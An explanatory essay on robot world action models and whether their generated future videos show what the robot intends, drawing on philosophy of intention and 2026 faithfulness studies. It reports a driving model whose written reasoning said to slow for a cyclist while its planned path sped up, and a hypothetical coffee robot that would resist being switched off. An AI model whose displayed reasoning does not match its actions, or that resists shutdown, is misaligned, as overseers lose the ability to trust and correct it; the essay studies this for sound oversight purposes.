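# Whether a robot policy's generated future observations show what it intends to do

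## How a robot policy can generate its future before its actions

A robot policy is a learned function that turns a robot's observations and an instruction into movements. Most policies go straight from camera images to motor commands. A newer kind also generates pictures of the moments ahead (the gripper closing on a block, the block hanging over a bowl), and some of these policies generate the pictures first and derive the commands from them. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, presented an early system of this sort, UniPi, and counted it as an advantage that people can check a video plan. Whether such a picture shows what the robot is going to do depends on how the system produces the picture and the commands, and there are at least half a dozen ways to design this.

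### Terms

An *observation* is the data from a robot's sensors at one moment, usually one or more camera images and often the positions of its joints. From this and a short text instruction, the policy computes an *action chunk*, a sequence of motor commands that it outputs in a single call. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter policy described in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026), outputs 48 commands per chunk for its two-armed robots and runs them at 30 per second, so each chunk covers 1.6 seconds.

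The *generated future* is the set of images a policy predicts for the period ahead. A policy that learns to predict both future observations and actions is called a *world action model* (WAM). Researchers usually make one by taking a video generator pretrained on huge amounts of ordinary footage and training it further on robot recordings.

Most of these systems work on *latents* instead of pixels. An encoder compresses the video into a much smaller grid of numbers, and a decoder can turn the grid back into images. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* reports that Wan 2.2, a video generator that many WAMs build on, compresses video fourfold in time and sixteenfold along each side of the image. The policy can produce commands directly from the latents, without the decoder, so it may generate a future that no one ever renders. An inspector can easily recover the frames by running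 the decoder.

Modern video generators produce their latents by *denoising*. Training takes a clean clip $y$, mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$ in some proportion $s$,

$$y_s = (1-s)\,\epsilon + s\,y,$$

and teaches the network to output the direction from noise to clip, $y - \epsilon$. At run time the network starts from pure noise ($s=0$) and takes a handful of steps along the directions it outputs, until it arrives at a clean clip ($s=1$). An action chunk is also just a block of numbers, and the same recipe works for it. Stopping early leaves a half-finished picture with noise still in it. Several robot policies do stop early, to save time.

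The generated images are then turned into commands by an *inverse dynamics model*, which infers the commands that lead from a current observation to a later one. A forward dynamics model, by contrast, takes commands and predicts what the camera will see. *MVISTA-4D* (2026) describes recovering an action from a pair of frames as "ill-posed". Different commands can produce frames that look the same, as when a gripper holds a block gently or squeezes it hard.

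### The formula and what it leaves open

Write $o$ for the current observation, $l$ for the instruction, $v$ for the future video and $a$ for the action chunk. An ordinary policy models $p(a \mid o, l)$, the probability of each action chunk given what the robot sees and what someone has told it to do. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, give the version that many WAMs use:

$$p(a \mid o, l) = \int p(v \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, l, v)\; dv.$$

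The first factor is the video generator, which assigns a probability to each future, given the scene and the instruction. The second is the inverse dynamics model, which predicts the commands for a given future. The integral averages these predictions over all futures, weighting each future by its probability.

Suppose a robot can reach for a block from the left or from the right, and the generator gives these two futures probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose also that the inverse dynamics model outputs a reach from the left 95 percent of the time when the video shows a reach from the left, and 5 percent of the time when it shows a reach from the right. The policy then reaches from the left with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68.

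Running systems don't compute this average. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes LingBot-VA, a policy that draws one future and then one action chunk to go with it. Each run therefore generates one particular future, which is the one an inspector would want to see.

The formula is also weaker than it looks. It follows from the rules of probability for any joint distribution over videos and actions, whatever process produces them. In *AnyStep-WAM* (2026) the same identity comes with the remark that it "does not prescribe a generation order". Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, write out both orders side by side:

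$$p(v, a \mid o, l) = p(v \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid v, o, l) = p(a \mid o, l)\; p(v \mid a, o, l).$$

The expression to the left of the second equals sign describes predicting a video and then inferring actions, while the one to the right describes picking actions and then predicting what they will look like. Both are exact descriptions of the same distribution, so the first expression's appearance in a paper does not by itself establish whether the robot generates the video or the actions first.

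### A block and a bowl

UniPi is the easiest system to follow from end to end. In one of its test tasks, a simulated robot had to put a block in a bowl. The system starts with one image of the table and a line of text, which a text encoder turns into numbers. A video diffusion model, conditioned on the text and the image, generates 10 frames of 48 by 64 pixels, spaced well apart in time. These show steps such as the arm over the block, the arm holding it, and the arm over the bowl. A second model of the same size fills in the gaps, bringing the total to 20 frames. Du and colleagues chose the resolution so that a viewer could still make out the blocks.

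Next, a separate, very small network turns each frame into a command of seven numbers, six for the arm's joints and one for contact. When the contact number exceeds 0.5, the simulator attaches the nearest block to the gripper. A conventional joint controller drives the arm towards the six joint targets, with a two-second limit because some targets are physically out of reach. The small network never receives the instruction, so if the instruction specifies the red bowl and the arm goes there, the information about which bowl to choose came through the video.

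UniPi completed 51.6 percent of these bowl tasks. The best comparison method, which denoised the robot's joint commands directly and generated no video, completed 14.8 percent. Both rates are low by 2026 standards.

Suppose the gripper clips the block and knocks it sideways. The robot in UniPi's experiments would have carried on, because it ran *open-loop*, executing the whole command sequence from the first video without taking another picture. Du and colleagues also describe *closed-loop* control, in which the system generates a new plan after each step, but they avoided it to save computation. Their model could take a minute to generate a highly photorealistic video.

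The systems of 2026 do close the loop. DreamZero generates a chunk, moves the robot, and then overwrites the generated frames in its memory with real camera frames before generating again. In the case of the displaced block, the next clip starts from where the block now lies. Li and colleagues saw why this overwriting matters when they tried a faster arrangement for LingBot-VA, in which the system computes its next prediction while the arm is still moving. The camera frames for that movement aren't available yet, so the system's last forecast takes their place in memory. The video generator tended to continue this forecast smoothly rather than adjust to the latest real image, and the robot drifted. To correct this, they recompute the forecast from the most recent real observation and the commands now under way.

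Anyone inspecting these futures could see the whole task in UniPi's clip, from table to bowl, but can see only the next second or two in DreamZero's, which is replaced by a new clip almost at once.

### From visual foresight to world action models

Robots used predicted images before UniPi. In Deep Visual Foresight (2017), Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine trained a network to predict future pixels from a robot's commands, and a planner used the predictions to choose among commands (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, *World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, 2026). Each predicted image is a *candidate-conditioned future*, a prediction of what would happen if the robot ran a particular chunk of commands. UniPi reversed the order by generating a video from the instruction and the scene, then producing the commands. This video is a *nominal future*, the one that accompanies whatever the policy itself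 would do. Both kinds are in use today.

Before UniPi, much of the field had moved away from predicting images. Systems such as PlaNet and Dreamer planned or trained policies in compact latent states, without needing to decode each state into an image. UniPi returned to generating images, but few systems followed it at first, apparently mostly because of the cost. NVIDIA puts the computation for pretraining its video generator at around 167 zettaFLOPs (1.67 × 10²³ operations), far more than most robotics laboratories can afford. GR-1, published in 2023 like UniPi, used a much smaller network to predict future images and actions together.

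Then strong video generators with downloadable weights appeared, including Wan and NVIDIA's Cosmos, and laboratories could start from those. LingBot-VA and Cosmos Policy came out in January 2026 and DreamZero in February. Cosmos Policy, unusually, encodes commands as extra latent frames in the video, so the generator denoises them as if they were images. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) covers using the system both as a direct policy and with a planner that relies on its predictions of the resulting state. The planner brings the older idea of conditioning predictions on candidate actions into the new type of system.

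### What the action part can read

Inside these networks, video and actions are two streams of tokens, and an *attention mask* determines which tokens can use information from which others. Changing only the mask changes the design. Yu and colleagues built four designs this way, using the same video backbone and training recipe. A separate project by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), also called *OpenWAM*, offers similar options, in which action tokens attend to video tokens, video tokens attend to action tokens, both, or neither. Two further designs work without a finished video at run time.

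| Design | What the action part can read | Viewable future at run time? | Does it precede the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-then-action | The generated future, often with other inputs | Yes, if denoising runs to the end | Yes |
| Joint generation | The future while it is still forming | Yes, if denoising runs to the end | No, they form together |
| Action-then-video | Observation and instruction | Yes | No, it follows |
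| Decoupled | Observation and instruction | Yes | The order makes no difference |
| Conditioning on video features | Internal features of the video generator | Usually not | The features do |
| Prediction only in training | Features of the current observation | No | There is none |

**Video-then-action** is the design people tend to have in mind when they talk about watching a robot's plan. UniPi is its strictest form because its action network reads only images. In LingBot-VA, the action part reads the predicted latents along with the instruction, earlier observations and earlier commands. Li and colleagues have a good reason for including these other inputs, because two neighbouring frames may not show whether the gripper has already grasped something. But the inputs also mean that the commands no longer depend on the predicted video alone.

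LingBot-VA also stops denoising its video early. In the experiments, it runs three denoising steps on the video, to $s = 0.6$, and then ten steps to produce clean actions. The action part therefore receives video that is still about 40 percent noise by weight. Anyone who wants to inspect clear frames has to finish the denoising separately, and the action part never received those frames.

Yu and colleagues tested how much the extra inputs matter. They paired a video generator that had been further trained on a new task with inverse dynamics models that had not. The "full context" model could read the instruction and the history, while the "local context" model got only the current observation, the joint positions and the generated future. Both had trained on successful demonstrations plus the outcomes of alternative commands from the same starting states. Across four new simulated tasks,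 the local-context model succeeded 84.0 percent of the time and the full-context model 47.0 percent. The local-context model couldn't read the instruction, so it had to rely on the scene and the video, which can evidently be enough. Its success depends heavily on the training data, though, since a local-context model trained on demonstrations alone succeeded only 21.5 percent of the time.

Another gap in this design is that the action part is trained on recordings of what really happened, but at run time it works from generated footage, with any mistakes it contains.

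**Joint generation** denoises video and actions together, with each conditioned on the other's partly denoised state. DreamZero does this with a single network and the same noise level for both. Neither is computed first, so the action chunk is finished by the time the video is clear. Software could still hold the chunk back while someone looks at the video.

Ye and colleagues write DreamZero's distribution as video prediction times inverse dynamics, and the inverse dynamics factor doesn't contain the instruction. Taken literally, this means the instruction affects the commands only through the video, as in UniPi. But the network they train also receives the instruction while it denoises the actions, so the instruction could affect the commands directly. Whether the network behaves like the formula therefore has to be tested.

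A faster variant, DreamZero-Flash, weakens the link between the generated video and the actions in another way. Its training pairs actions at every noise level with video that is mostly noise (on average only an eighth of the way to clean), so the network learns to finish the actions while the video is still noisy. This cuts the process from four denoising steps to one and the delay from about 350 to 150 milliseconds. *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (2026) also trains the action part against future latents at every noise level, including nearly pure noise. Engineers can therefore choose how far to denoise the future before the robot acts, and the need for speed favours less denoising.

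In **action-then-video**, the policy picks its commands from the observation and the instruction, and a forward dynamics model then renders the consequences. The viewer sees the same sort of clip, but it forecasts the result of a choice the policy has already made. The forecast can be useful provided that it varies with the commands, which isn't guaranteed. Yu and colleagues gave forward models 16 different command sequences from the same starting state and checked whether each predicted clip was closest to the real outcome of its own commands. A model trained only on demonstrations got 21.1 percent right, where guessing would give about 6. Training on alternative commands and their outcomes raised that to 71.3 percent.

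In the **decoupled** design, a policy predicts future observations and actions in separate streams, and neither stream has access to the other's predictions. When the two agree, it is because both start from the same scene and instruction and were trained on the same recordings. A demonstration video would not show that the streams are separate.

The robot's success rate also wouldn't show whether a policy can use its generated future to choose actions. On four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, Yu and colleagues measured average success of 98.6 percent for video-then-action, 98.0 for decoupled, 97.6 for joint generation and 96.8 for action-then-video. Policies that can't use their generated future therefore do about as well on this benchmark as those that can, but these scores are close to the ceiling, and harder tasks might show larger differences between the designs.

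**Conditioning on video features** skips most of the work of making a video. The system runs the video generator only part of the way and passes the activity of its inner layers to the action part. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) note in *From World Models to World Action Models* that this makes the link between the two parts harder to inspect. The link may not show whether the policy uses information about the future or just features that correlate with the task. *LaWAM* (2026) is close to video-then-action because it predicts a future before it acts. Its prediction is a single set of visual features for the end of the chunk, with no frames in between, so it can be inspected, but not by eye.

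With **prediction only in training**, the policy generates no future observations on the robot, so an inspector has none to decode. Fast-WAM learns to predict video and actions together, with a mask that keeps the action tokens from reading future frames. On the robot, it drops the video branch, passes the current image through the backbone once and computes the commands in 190 milliseconds. How much this hurts the robot's performance is disputed.

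Fast-WAM is still a world action model. Zhang and colleagues define the term as a policy that couples its actions with observation prediction during inference, but they allow the coupling to be "explicit, latent, joint, or auxiliary". Of these, the auxiliary kind can discard its video branch before the robot moves. A buyer or regulator therefore can't tell from the name alone whether a policy will generate any video to watch.

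## What the transparency claim says and what "intends" means in it

Most people who call these policies transparent have debugging in mind. Du and colleagues called video plans "naturally interpretable by humans" and gave this as a reason engineers could easily diagnose and debug a video planner. NVIDIA's glossary page *What Is a World Action Model?* lists "Interpretability and Debuggability" among the benefits. Developers can inspect the predicted frames to separate faults in the world model from faults in the action pipeline, faster than they could with a policy that outputs only commands. If a robot drops a plate, for example, an engineer would start with the part that produced the commands if the predicted frames showed a firm grip, or with the video generator if they showed the gripper closing on air.

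The humanoid robot company 1X made a similar claim in a 2025 report on its world model. Its engineers can look at predicted futures and see, for instance, that one policy does worse than another when an object is turned a certain way. These candidate-conditioned futures come from a separate model, so the method works even for a policy that never generates images.

Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026) write in *GreenWAM* that their policy predicts a video along with each action chunk, so "it shows what it expects to happen". Other developers use the stronger word "intended". In 1X's *From Video to Action* (2026), the world model "rolls out the intended future" and a second model extracts the robot's movements from it. NVIDIA's glossary describes a model that predicts a compressed form of "the intended transition".

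"Intends" doesn't have a settled meaning in this field. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) uses "intention" for a latent code that the action part reads, and the robot runs without the branch that generates video. Zhang and colleagues use "human intent" for the task a person gives the robot, such as driving from A to B.

The modest version of the transparency claim is that generated futures help developers find faults. The strong version is that a generated future reveals what the robot intends to do. None of these developers argues for the strong version directly, but they imply it when they use the word "intended". This is the version that would matter to someone deciding whether to let a robot go ahead.

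The modest claim has some support. When 1X's engineers told the company's NEO humanoid to pull a tissue, the model sometimes generated a video of NEO picking up the whole box. When NEO executed visibly bad videos like this one, it succeeded close to 0 percent of the time. Good-looking videos were a less reliable sign of the outcome, since NEO's hand sometimes stopped short of the object or went past it even when the video showed success.

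### Forecasts, plans and goals

A *forecast* is an estimate of what will happen. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) asked how such an estimate differs from an expression of intention. The same sentence can be used for either. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which a student who hasn't revised may say as an estimate and a student who wants to be thrown off the course may say to announce a decision. Anscombe distinguished the two by how the speaker would justify the sentence. Someone making an estimate would offer evidence that it is true, while someone expressing an intention would give a reason for the action.

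A generated video comes with no justification of either sort, but we can also tell the two apart by what happens after a mistake. Anscombe describes a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. Their lists may match word for word. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that when a list doesn't match what is in the basket, the shopper changes what is in the basket, while the detective changes the list. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*.

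A robot's generated future can work as either the shopper's list or the detective's. *World-Coherent Decoding* (2026) describes the predicted state both as "an implicit goal" for the action part to reach and as a hypothesis that can be checked against later observations. In a video-then-action policy such as LingBot-VA, the action part produces commands to match the predicted frames, as the shopper fills the basket to match the list. When the system later overwrites those frames with real ones, it corrects the prediction to match what happened, as the detective corrects his list. In an action-then-video policy, the video serves only as the detective's list.

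Roboticists use *plan* to mean little more than a sequence of actions. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) defines a plan as a sequence of actions that takes the robot from its current state to its goal, at some total cost. The philosopher Michael Bratman has a more demanding account, in which a plan is a commitment, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). A person with a plan tends to keep it without reconsidering, reasons from it about what else to do, and tries to keep it consistent with their other plans and beliefs. These plans usually start out partial, and the person fills in the details as the time comes.

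UniPi's clip starts as a few widely spaced frames, so it looks rather like this. The robot sticks to the clip, but only because it runs open-loop. The policies of 2026 keep replacing their clips, and each new clip may not agree with the last. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these policies also run a fixed number of commands before replanning, whether or not the imagined future still fits what is happening. The paper adds a verifier that compares the prediction with the camera's view, lets the robot continue while the two agree, and triggers a new plan when they diverge. This is closer to Bratman's kind of commitment, which a person can give up for good reason, but the robot's commitment covers only a single run of commands.

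A *goal* is an outcome that behaviour is directed at. Zhang and colleagues describe a robot's task as driving the world from an initial state into a "goal set", the states that would count as done. The last frame of a generated future often doesn't show one of these states. DreamZero's clip, for example, ends when its chunk does, perhaps with the arm halfway to the plate. What the robot does when something goes wrong is better evidence of its goal. If someone pushes the plate away twice and the arm follows it each time, it is reasonable to conclude that reaching the plate is the goal.

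### Intention as a reason for acting

Philosophers distinguish an intention for the future, an action done intentionally, and the intention *with which* someone acts, as when a person types with the intention of finishing an article. The last is the most useful for robots because it connects an action to its purpose. It also separates what people intend from what they merely foresee. In a case from Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he realises the water is poisoned. He foresees that it will poison the people inside, but he intends only to pump. According to the Stanford entry, he nevertheless poisons them intentionally, so ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

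Many people think the distinction matters morally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* describes the principle that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even though causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned the distinction into a test. Take an agent that chose action $a$, which led to outcome $o$. Pick some other action $a'$ and suppose that it was guaranteed to lead to $o$ as well. If this would make $a'$ just as good for the agent, then the agent intended $o$. Writing $U(a)$ for the expected utility of the chosen action and $U(a';\,o)$ for the expected utility of the alternative with $o$ guaranteed, the condition is

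$$U(a) \le U(a';\, o).$$

In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He intended to get the money, because he would happily leave the garage alone if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway. The test also counts the means to a goal as intended. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps if that step's result were guaranteed.

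Sometimes an agent has several reasons for acting, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues therefore allow the guarantee to cover a set of outcomes, but it must be a smallest set that makes the alternative as good. Without this condition, one could add any side effect to the set, such as the newsletter a charity sends to its donors, and count it as intended.

Because an observer usually can't see an agent's utilities, Ward and colleagues give a behavioural version of the test, which is to change the world so that the outcome is guaranteed and see whether the agent behaves differently. They apply it to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. An agent trained on such levels learned to run right and got the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so it hadn't been running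 to get the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. On an ordinary level, a video of either agent would show it running right and ending at the coin.

The behavioural test can give the wrong answer. Ward and colleagues prove that it agrees with the utility version if the agent always does what is best for it, however the world changes, and prefers one action to another only for a real gain. Learned systems don't fully meet these conditions. In one trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Guaranteeing that the user had this knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so on a naive reading GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence triggered a refusal.

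Still, the definition suits robots well. Ward and colleagues wanted to avoid the dispute over whether AI systems can have intentions at all, and their definition depends only on what the system would do if circumstances were different.

### A cup on the way to a plate

Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch a plate from a crowded table. The generated video shows the arm sweeping across the table, a cup tipping over, and the gripper closing on the plate. Knocking over the cup could be one of the policy's goals, or it could be a side effect that the policy accepts to take a shorter path. Or the video generator may predict that the cup will fall without that prediction affecting which path the arm takes.

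Some made-up utilities show how these differ. The plate has a utility of 10. The arm can sweep through the cup or go around it, and going around takes one second longer.

- **Goal.** A fallen cup is worth 2 and time costs nothing. Sweeping scores 12 and going round scores 10. If the cup were guaranteed to fall anyway, going round would also score 12, so the policy intends the fall.
- **Accepted side effect.** A second costs 1 and a fallen cup costs 0.5. Sweeping scores 9.5 and going round scores 9. With the fall guaranteed, going round drops to 8.5, so the policy doesn't intend the fall.
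- **Mere expectation.** A second costs 1 and the cup counts for nothing. Sweeping scores 10 and going round scores 9, with or without the guarantee. The policy doesn't intend the fall here either.

All three policies sweep, and the same video could accompany each of them. Ward and colleagues' test identifies the policy for which the effect is the goal but gives the same result for the other two, so separating those requires a different change to the scene. Suppose a clearer table makes going round only 0.3 seconds longer, so that it scores 9.7. Under the policy that accepts the side effect, sweeping scores 9.5, so the arm goes round. Under the policy that gives the cup no weight, sweeping scores 10, so the arm still sweeps.

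The table below gives the expected behaviour under three such changes. It also includes the possibility that the cup blocks the plate and the arm knocks the cup over to reach the plate.

| Why the cup falls | Cup already lying where it fell in the video | Cup moved to the far side of the table | Way round almost as short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Arm no longer makes for the cup | Arm goes after the cup | Arm still hits the cup |
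| Means of reaching the plate | Arm skips the shove | Arm leaves the cup alone | Arm goes round |
| Accepted side effect | Same path | Arm leaves the cup alone | Arm goes round |
| Mere expectation | Same path | Arm leaves the cup alone | Same path |

Every column describes a scene that isn't in the video, which shows only one course of events on the table as it is. A sharper or longer video would have the same limitation. An inspector could learn more by editing the starting image, perhaps by erasing the cup, and generating a new video for each change. But these videos would be evidence about the robot only if its actions follow its videos. The edited images would also have to stay close to the policy's training data, or the path might change just because the image is unfamiliar.

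The last row of the table raises a difficulty. A person who foresaw the fall and didn't care would also take the same path every time, as would the man at the pump who was only doing his job. Most people would still blame them, because they could have acted on what they knew. A robot's forecast, however, may sit in a part of the system that can't affect the commands.

Even a video that fully controls the robot's commands can show things the robot doesn't intend. A similar problem arises for David Velleman's proposal that intentions are a kind of self-fulfilling expectation, in which a person expects to do something and is moved to make the expectation come true. Bratman objected that people would then be just as motivated to act out other beliefs about themselves, such as the belief that they are about to trip over a step. People don't do this, but a video-then-action robot might. If the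 generator has picked up a clumsy reach from its training recordings, the robot will carry it out, and the cup will fall because the video showed it falling. It would be odd to conclude that the robot was trying to knock over the cup.

### When a generated future is worth watching

An inspector needs, among other things, what planning research calls legibility. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) treats a plan as legible to the extent that an observer can identify its goal, and notes that a planner has to optimise for this as well as for plan cost. Video generators are trained to match recordings, and that training does not reward them for making a goal obvious.

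For transparency to be meaningful, the future must tell an observer more than the instruction and the current image already do, and it must do so before the robot acts. The amount that it adds can be put in numbers. Take the block-reaching robot from the earlier example, with its 70–30 split between left and right in the videos and an arm that matches the video 95 percent of the time. Let $b$ be the side the arm really comes from. An observer who knows these rates but hasn't seen the video faces 0.904 bits of uncertainty about $b$, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. After the video, 0.286 bits remain on average. With $o$ for the current observation, $l$ for the instruction and $v$ for the video, the gain is

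$$I(b; v \mid o, l) = H(b \mid o, l) - H(b \mid o, l, v) = 0.904 - 0.286 = 0.618 \text{ bits}.$$

The gain would be zero if the robot always approached from the left, no matter how sharp the video was. It would also be zero if the video and the commands came from separate random draws, as they can in a decoupled policy. A newcomer might still learn from such a video, for example, which of two bowls the robot treats as red, but only because the newcomer doesn't yet know how the robot usually behaves.

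NEO's tissue box clearly passes this test, because nobody would guess from the words "pull tissue" that the robot was about to pick up the box. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to software that chooses among candidate actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. They argue that these predictions should be judged by how useful they are for making decisions, not only by how they look.

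The other requirement, that the information comes before the robot acts, depends on the model's speed. 1X's model took 11 seconds to generate 5 seconds of video, plus another second to extract the movements, so someone could watch the video while the robot waited. Newer systems run real-time control at 7 cycles per second, according to NVIDIA's glossary. A person couldn't approve predictions at that rate, though software might. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports on a survey that suggests using the predictions to check planned movements against physical rules before the robot executes them.

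### The argument in five premises

The strong claim is the conclusion of an argument with five premises:

1. The generated future determines the action.
2. The actions carry out what the video shows.
3. Events match the generated future.
4. An inspector can understand the generated future and use it before the robot acts.
5. What is visible in the generated future fixes the intention.

If all five hold, an inspector can tell what the robot intends to do by looking at the generated future. Any one of them can fail while the others hold or nearly hold.

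**The future determines the action.** The argument requires mediation, meaning that changing the generated future, with all else fixed, should change the action accordingly. In a decoupled policy, the arm might still sweep through the cup just as the video showed, but the video and the movement could stop matching as soon as the table is set up in an unusual way. The survey criticizes the field for having no metric for whether the imagined future and the executed movement are causally consistent.

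**The actions carry out the video.** Commands can depend on the video and still translate it badly. An inverse dynamics model that always stops the arm three centimetres short responds to every change in the video, but the arm never does what the video shows. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) lists this requirement first among those for a good inverse dynamics model, which should be "faithful", meaning that its commands reliably reproduce the predicted transition when the robot runs them.

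**Events match the future.** The arm may follow the frames perfectly while the cup, which is heavier than it looks, stays upright instead of tipping over as the frames showed. Whether events match the frames is separate from intention, since people often intend things that don't happen, and a policy's wrong forecast might even be a good guide to what it was trying to do. But an inspector also wants to know what is about to happen, and without a decent record of matches, there seems to be little reason to trust the video as a guide to anything.

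**An inspector can use the generated future.** Even a perfect forecast doesn't help if it arrives too late, plays too quickly, or shows an important object as a few blurred pixels at the edge of the frame. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* warns that explanations drawn from a robot's plan work only for someone who knows the robot's internal model intimately. Video seems to avoid this problem because anyone can watch it, but knowing which details matter is harder.

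**What is visible determines the intention.** The transparency claim needs this premise, as the cup example shows. Even if the video controlled the arm, the arm followed it, the cup fell as predicted and the inspector saw it all in advance, the inspector still wouldn't know whether the fall was a goal, a means, a side effect the policy accepted or something it gave no weight. Facts that no camera can record raise further problems of the same kind.

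Debugging needs much less than this. An engineer can study the frames the next day, so speed hardly matters, and a mismatch between the video and the real event is often what the engineer hopes to find. But the generated future still has to influence the action. If it doesn't, a bad video accompanying a failed grasp doesn't show that the video generator caused the failure, and sorting faults the way NVIDIA describes can go wrong.

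Sidorov and colleagues found that in some failures their policy correctly predicted the outcome of its own mistake, including blocks stacked in the wrong order. An engineer debugging the policy can conclude that the fault was in its choice of actions, not its forecast. But the predicted frames don't show whether the policy had misread the instruction or had never learned to change its actions when it forecast a bad outcome.

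## Whether the generated future determines the action

Testing whether a generated video determines the robot's action requires changing or removing the video and checking whether the robot's commands change. Comparing the video with the robot's movement isn't enough, because the two can match perfectly even if the video has no influence on the movement. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, and their results depended heavily on how familiar the scene was to the policy.

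### Mediation and faithfulness

To test for mediation, researchers change the generated future while holding fixed the camera image, the instruction and the random noise from which the policy denoises its commands. The action should then change to match the new future. If they replace a video of the arm reaching from the left with one of it reaching from the right, the arm should reach from the right. If the arm only wobbles, the video has some influence, but an inspector couldn't tell from it how the arm will move.

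Mediation comes in degrees. Write $\mathrm{do}(v')$ for overwriting the generated future with a different one, $v'$. If mediation is complete, the commands depend on nothing else:

$$p(a \mid o, l, \mathrm{do}(v')) = p(a \mid v').$$

If the generated future does not mediate the action, overwriting it has no effect on the action, and the left-hand side equals $p(a \mid o, l)$. In many policies, the mediation is partial.

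Research on language models has a related term, *faithfulness*, for whether a model's written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) applies it to driving models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. Ideally, the camera image leads to a description of the scene, then a justification, then a manoeuvre such as "lane keeping", and finally a path, with each step depending only on the one before it. The paper calls a policy *mechanistically* faithful if overwriting any step changes the path accordingly. For example, if "lane keeping" is replaced with "turn right", the car must turn right, because the original image can affect the path only through these steps.

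*Behavioural* faithfulness is weaker, but people can assess it from recordings alone. Foutter and colleagues check five pairs of links, such as whether the justification fits the scene and whether the path fits the justification. Each pair gets a score $R_i$ of 1 or 0, and the whole trace passes only if every pair does:

$$F = R_1 R_2 R_3 R_4 R_5.$$

A mechanistically faithful policy provably always passes a test of behavioural faithfulness, provided that the judge makes no mistakes. A policy that isn't mechanistically faithful can also pass, because it can compute its path in some other way and still produce reasoning that fits. An inspector who compares a robot's generated video with its movements is checking behavioural faithfulness.

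### Driving models that write out their reasons

Written reasoning is the closest parallel to a generated video, and it has been studied more. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving models, one trained on annotated demonstrations and a newer one trained further with reinforcement learning to reduce its path error. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched what the camera showed. The sideways error fell most reliably in scenes where the annotator judged the newer version's reasoning to be better. But it also fell in scenes where neither version's reasoning matched the view, and in some where the annotator preferred the older version's reasoning, so the driving could evidently improve without the reasoning improving.

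The group then trained a critic, called Pinocchio, to judge the five pairs, and used its scores as an extra reward. The training labels came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 percent of examples, depending on the pair. On about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, the share of traces that passed all five checks was 27.7 percent before reinforcement learning, 43.4 percent after training on path accuracy alone and 61.4 percent after training with the critic. The model trained with the critic had a path error about 4 percent higher than the one trained on path accuracy alone.

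The paper's last test is closer to an intervention. It used an image generator to add a hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. In the version trained with the critic, the written reasoning responded to the hazard in 18.2 percent of cases and the path in 31.8 percent, but both responded in matching ways in only 7.6 percent. The matching rate for Alpamayo-1.5 was 4.6 percent, but with so few scenes, the difference is only about two scenes. In one scene, the version trained on path accuracy generated reasoning that the car should slow down for the cyclist, then planned a path in which the car sped up.

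Even a matching response wouldn't have shown that the reasoning produced the path, because the researchers edited the image, which can affect both directly. The same problem arises when researchers edit a robot's starting image and generate a new video, since the edit may change the video and the movement separately. To test whether the video affects the movement, they have to keep the starting image fixed and edit the video itself.

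Video is less likely than text to match a robot's movement by chance, because a clip of a moving arm shows one path in some detail, while "Proceed carefully" fits many paths. The video can still match because it and the commands come from the same training.

### What the wiring guarantees

In some designs nobody needs an experiment to know that mediation is complete. UniPi is one example, since its action network reads only generated frames. *LeFlow* (2026) describes a more recent decoder of this kind, which computes each action from two neighbouring latents in a planned sequence and the difference between them:

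$$a_t = g(z_t,\; z_{t+1},\; z_{t+1} - z_t).$$

The architecture leaves no other route to the action, but parts of the video may still have no effect on it. A decoder like UniPi's could track the gripper and ignore the cup, so painting the cup out of the frames would leave the commands unchanged. LeFlow's latents also merge many observations that look different, so a plan that fully controls the robot may leave out details an inspector would want to see.

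Many decoders also read the current camera image, which gives them a second route to the action that bypasses the generated future. The inverse dynamics model in *AMPLIFY* (2025) reads the image, the robot's own joint state and a set of codes for the predicted motion. *VAMPO* (2026) describes the general pattern as converting a predicted future into actions "optionally together with additional conditioning signals". If the arm nearly always does the same thing in the same scene in the training recordings, the decoder can learn to choose commands from the scene and ignore the predicted motion, with almost no increase in training error. The architecture allows the generated future to determine the action, but whether it does depends on the training data.

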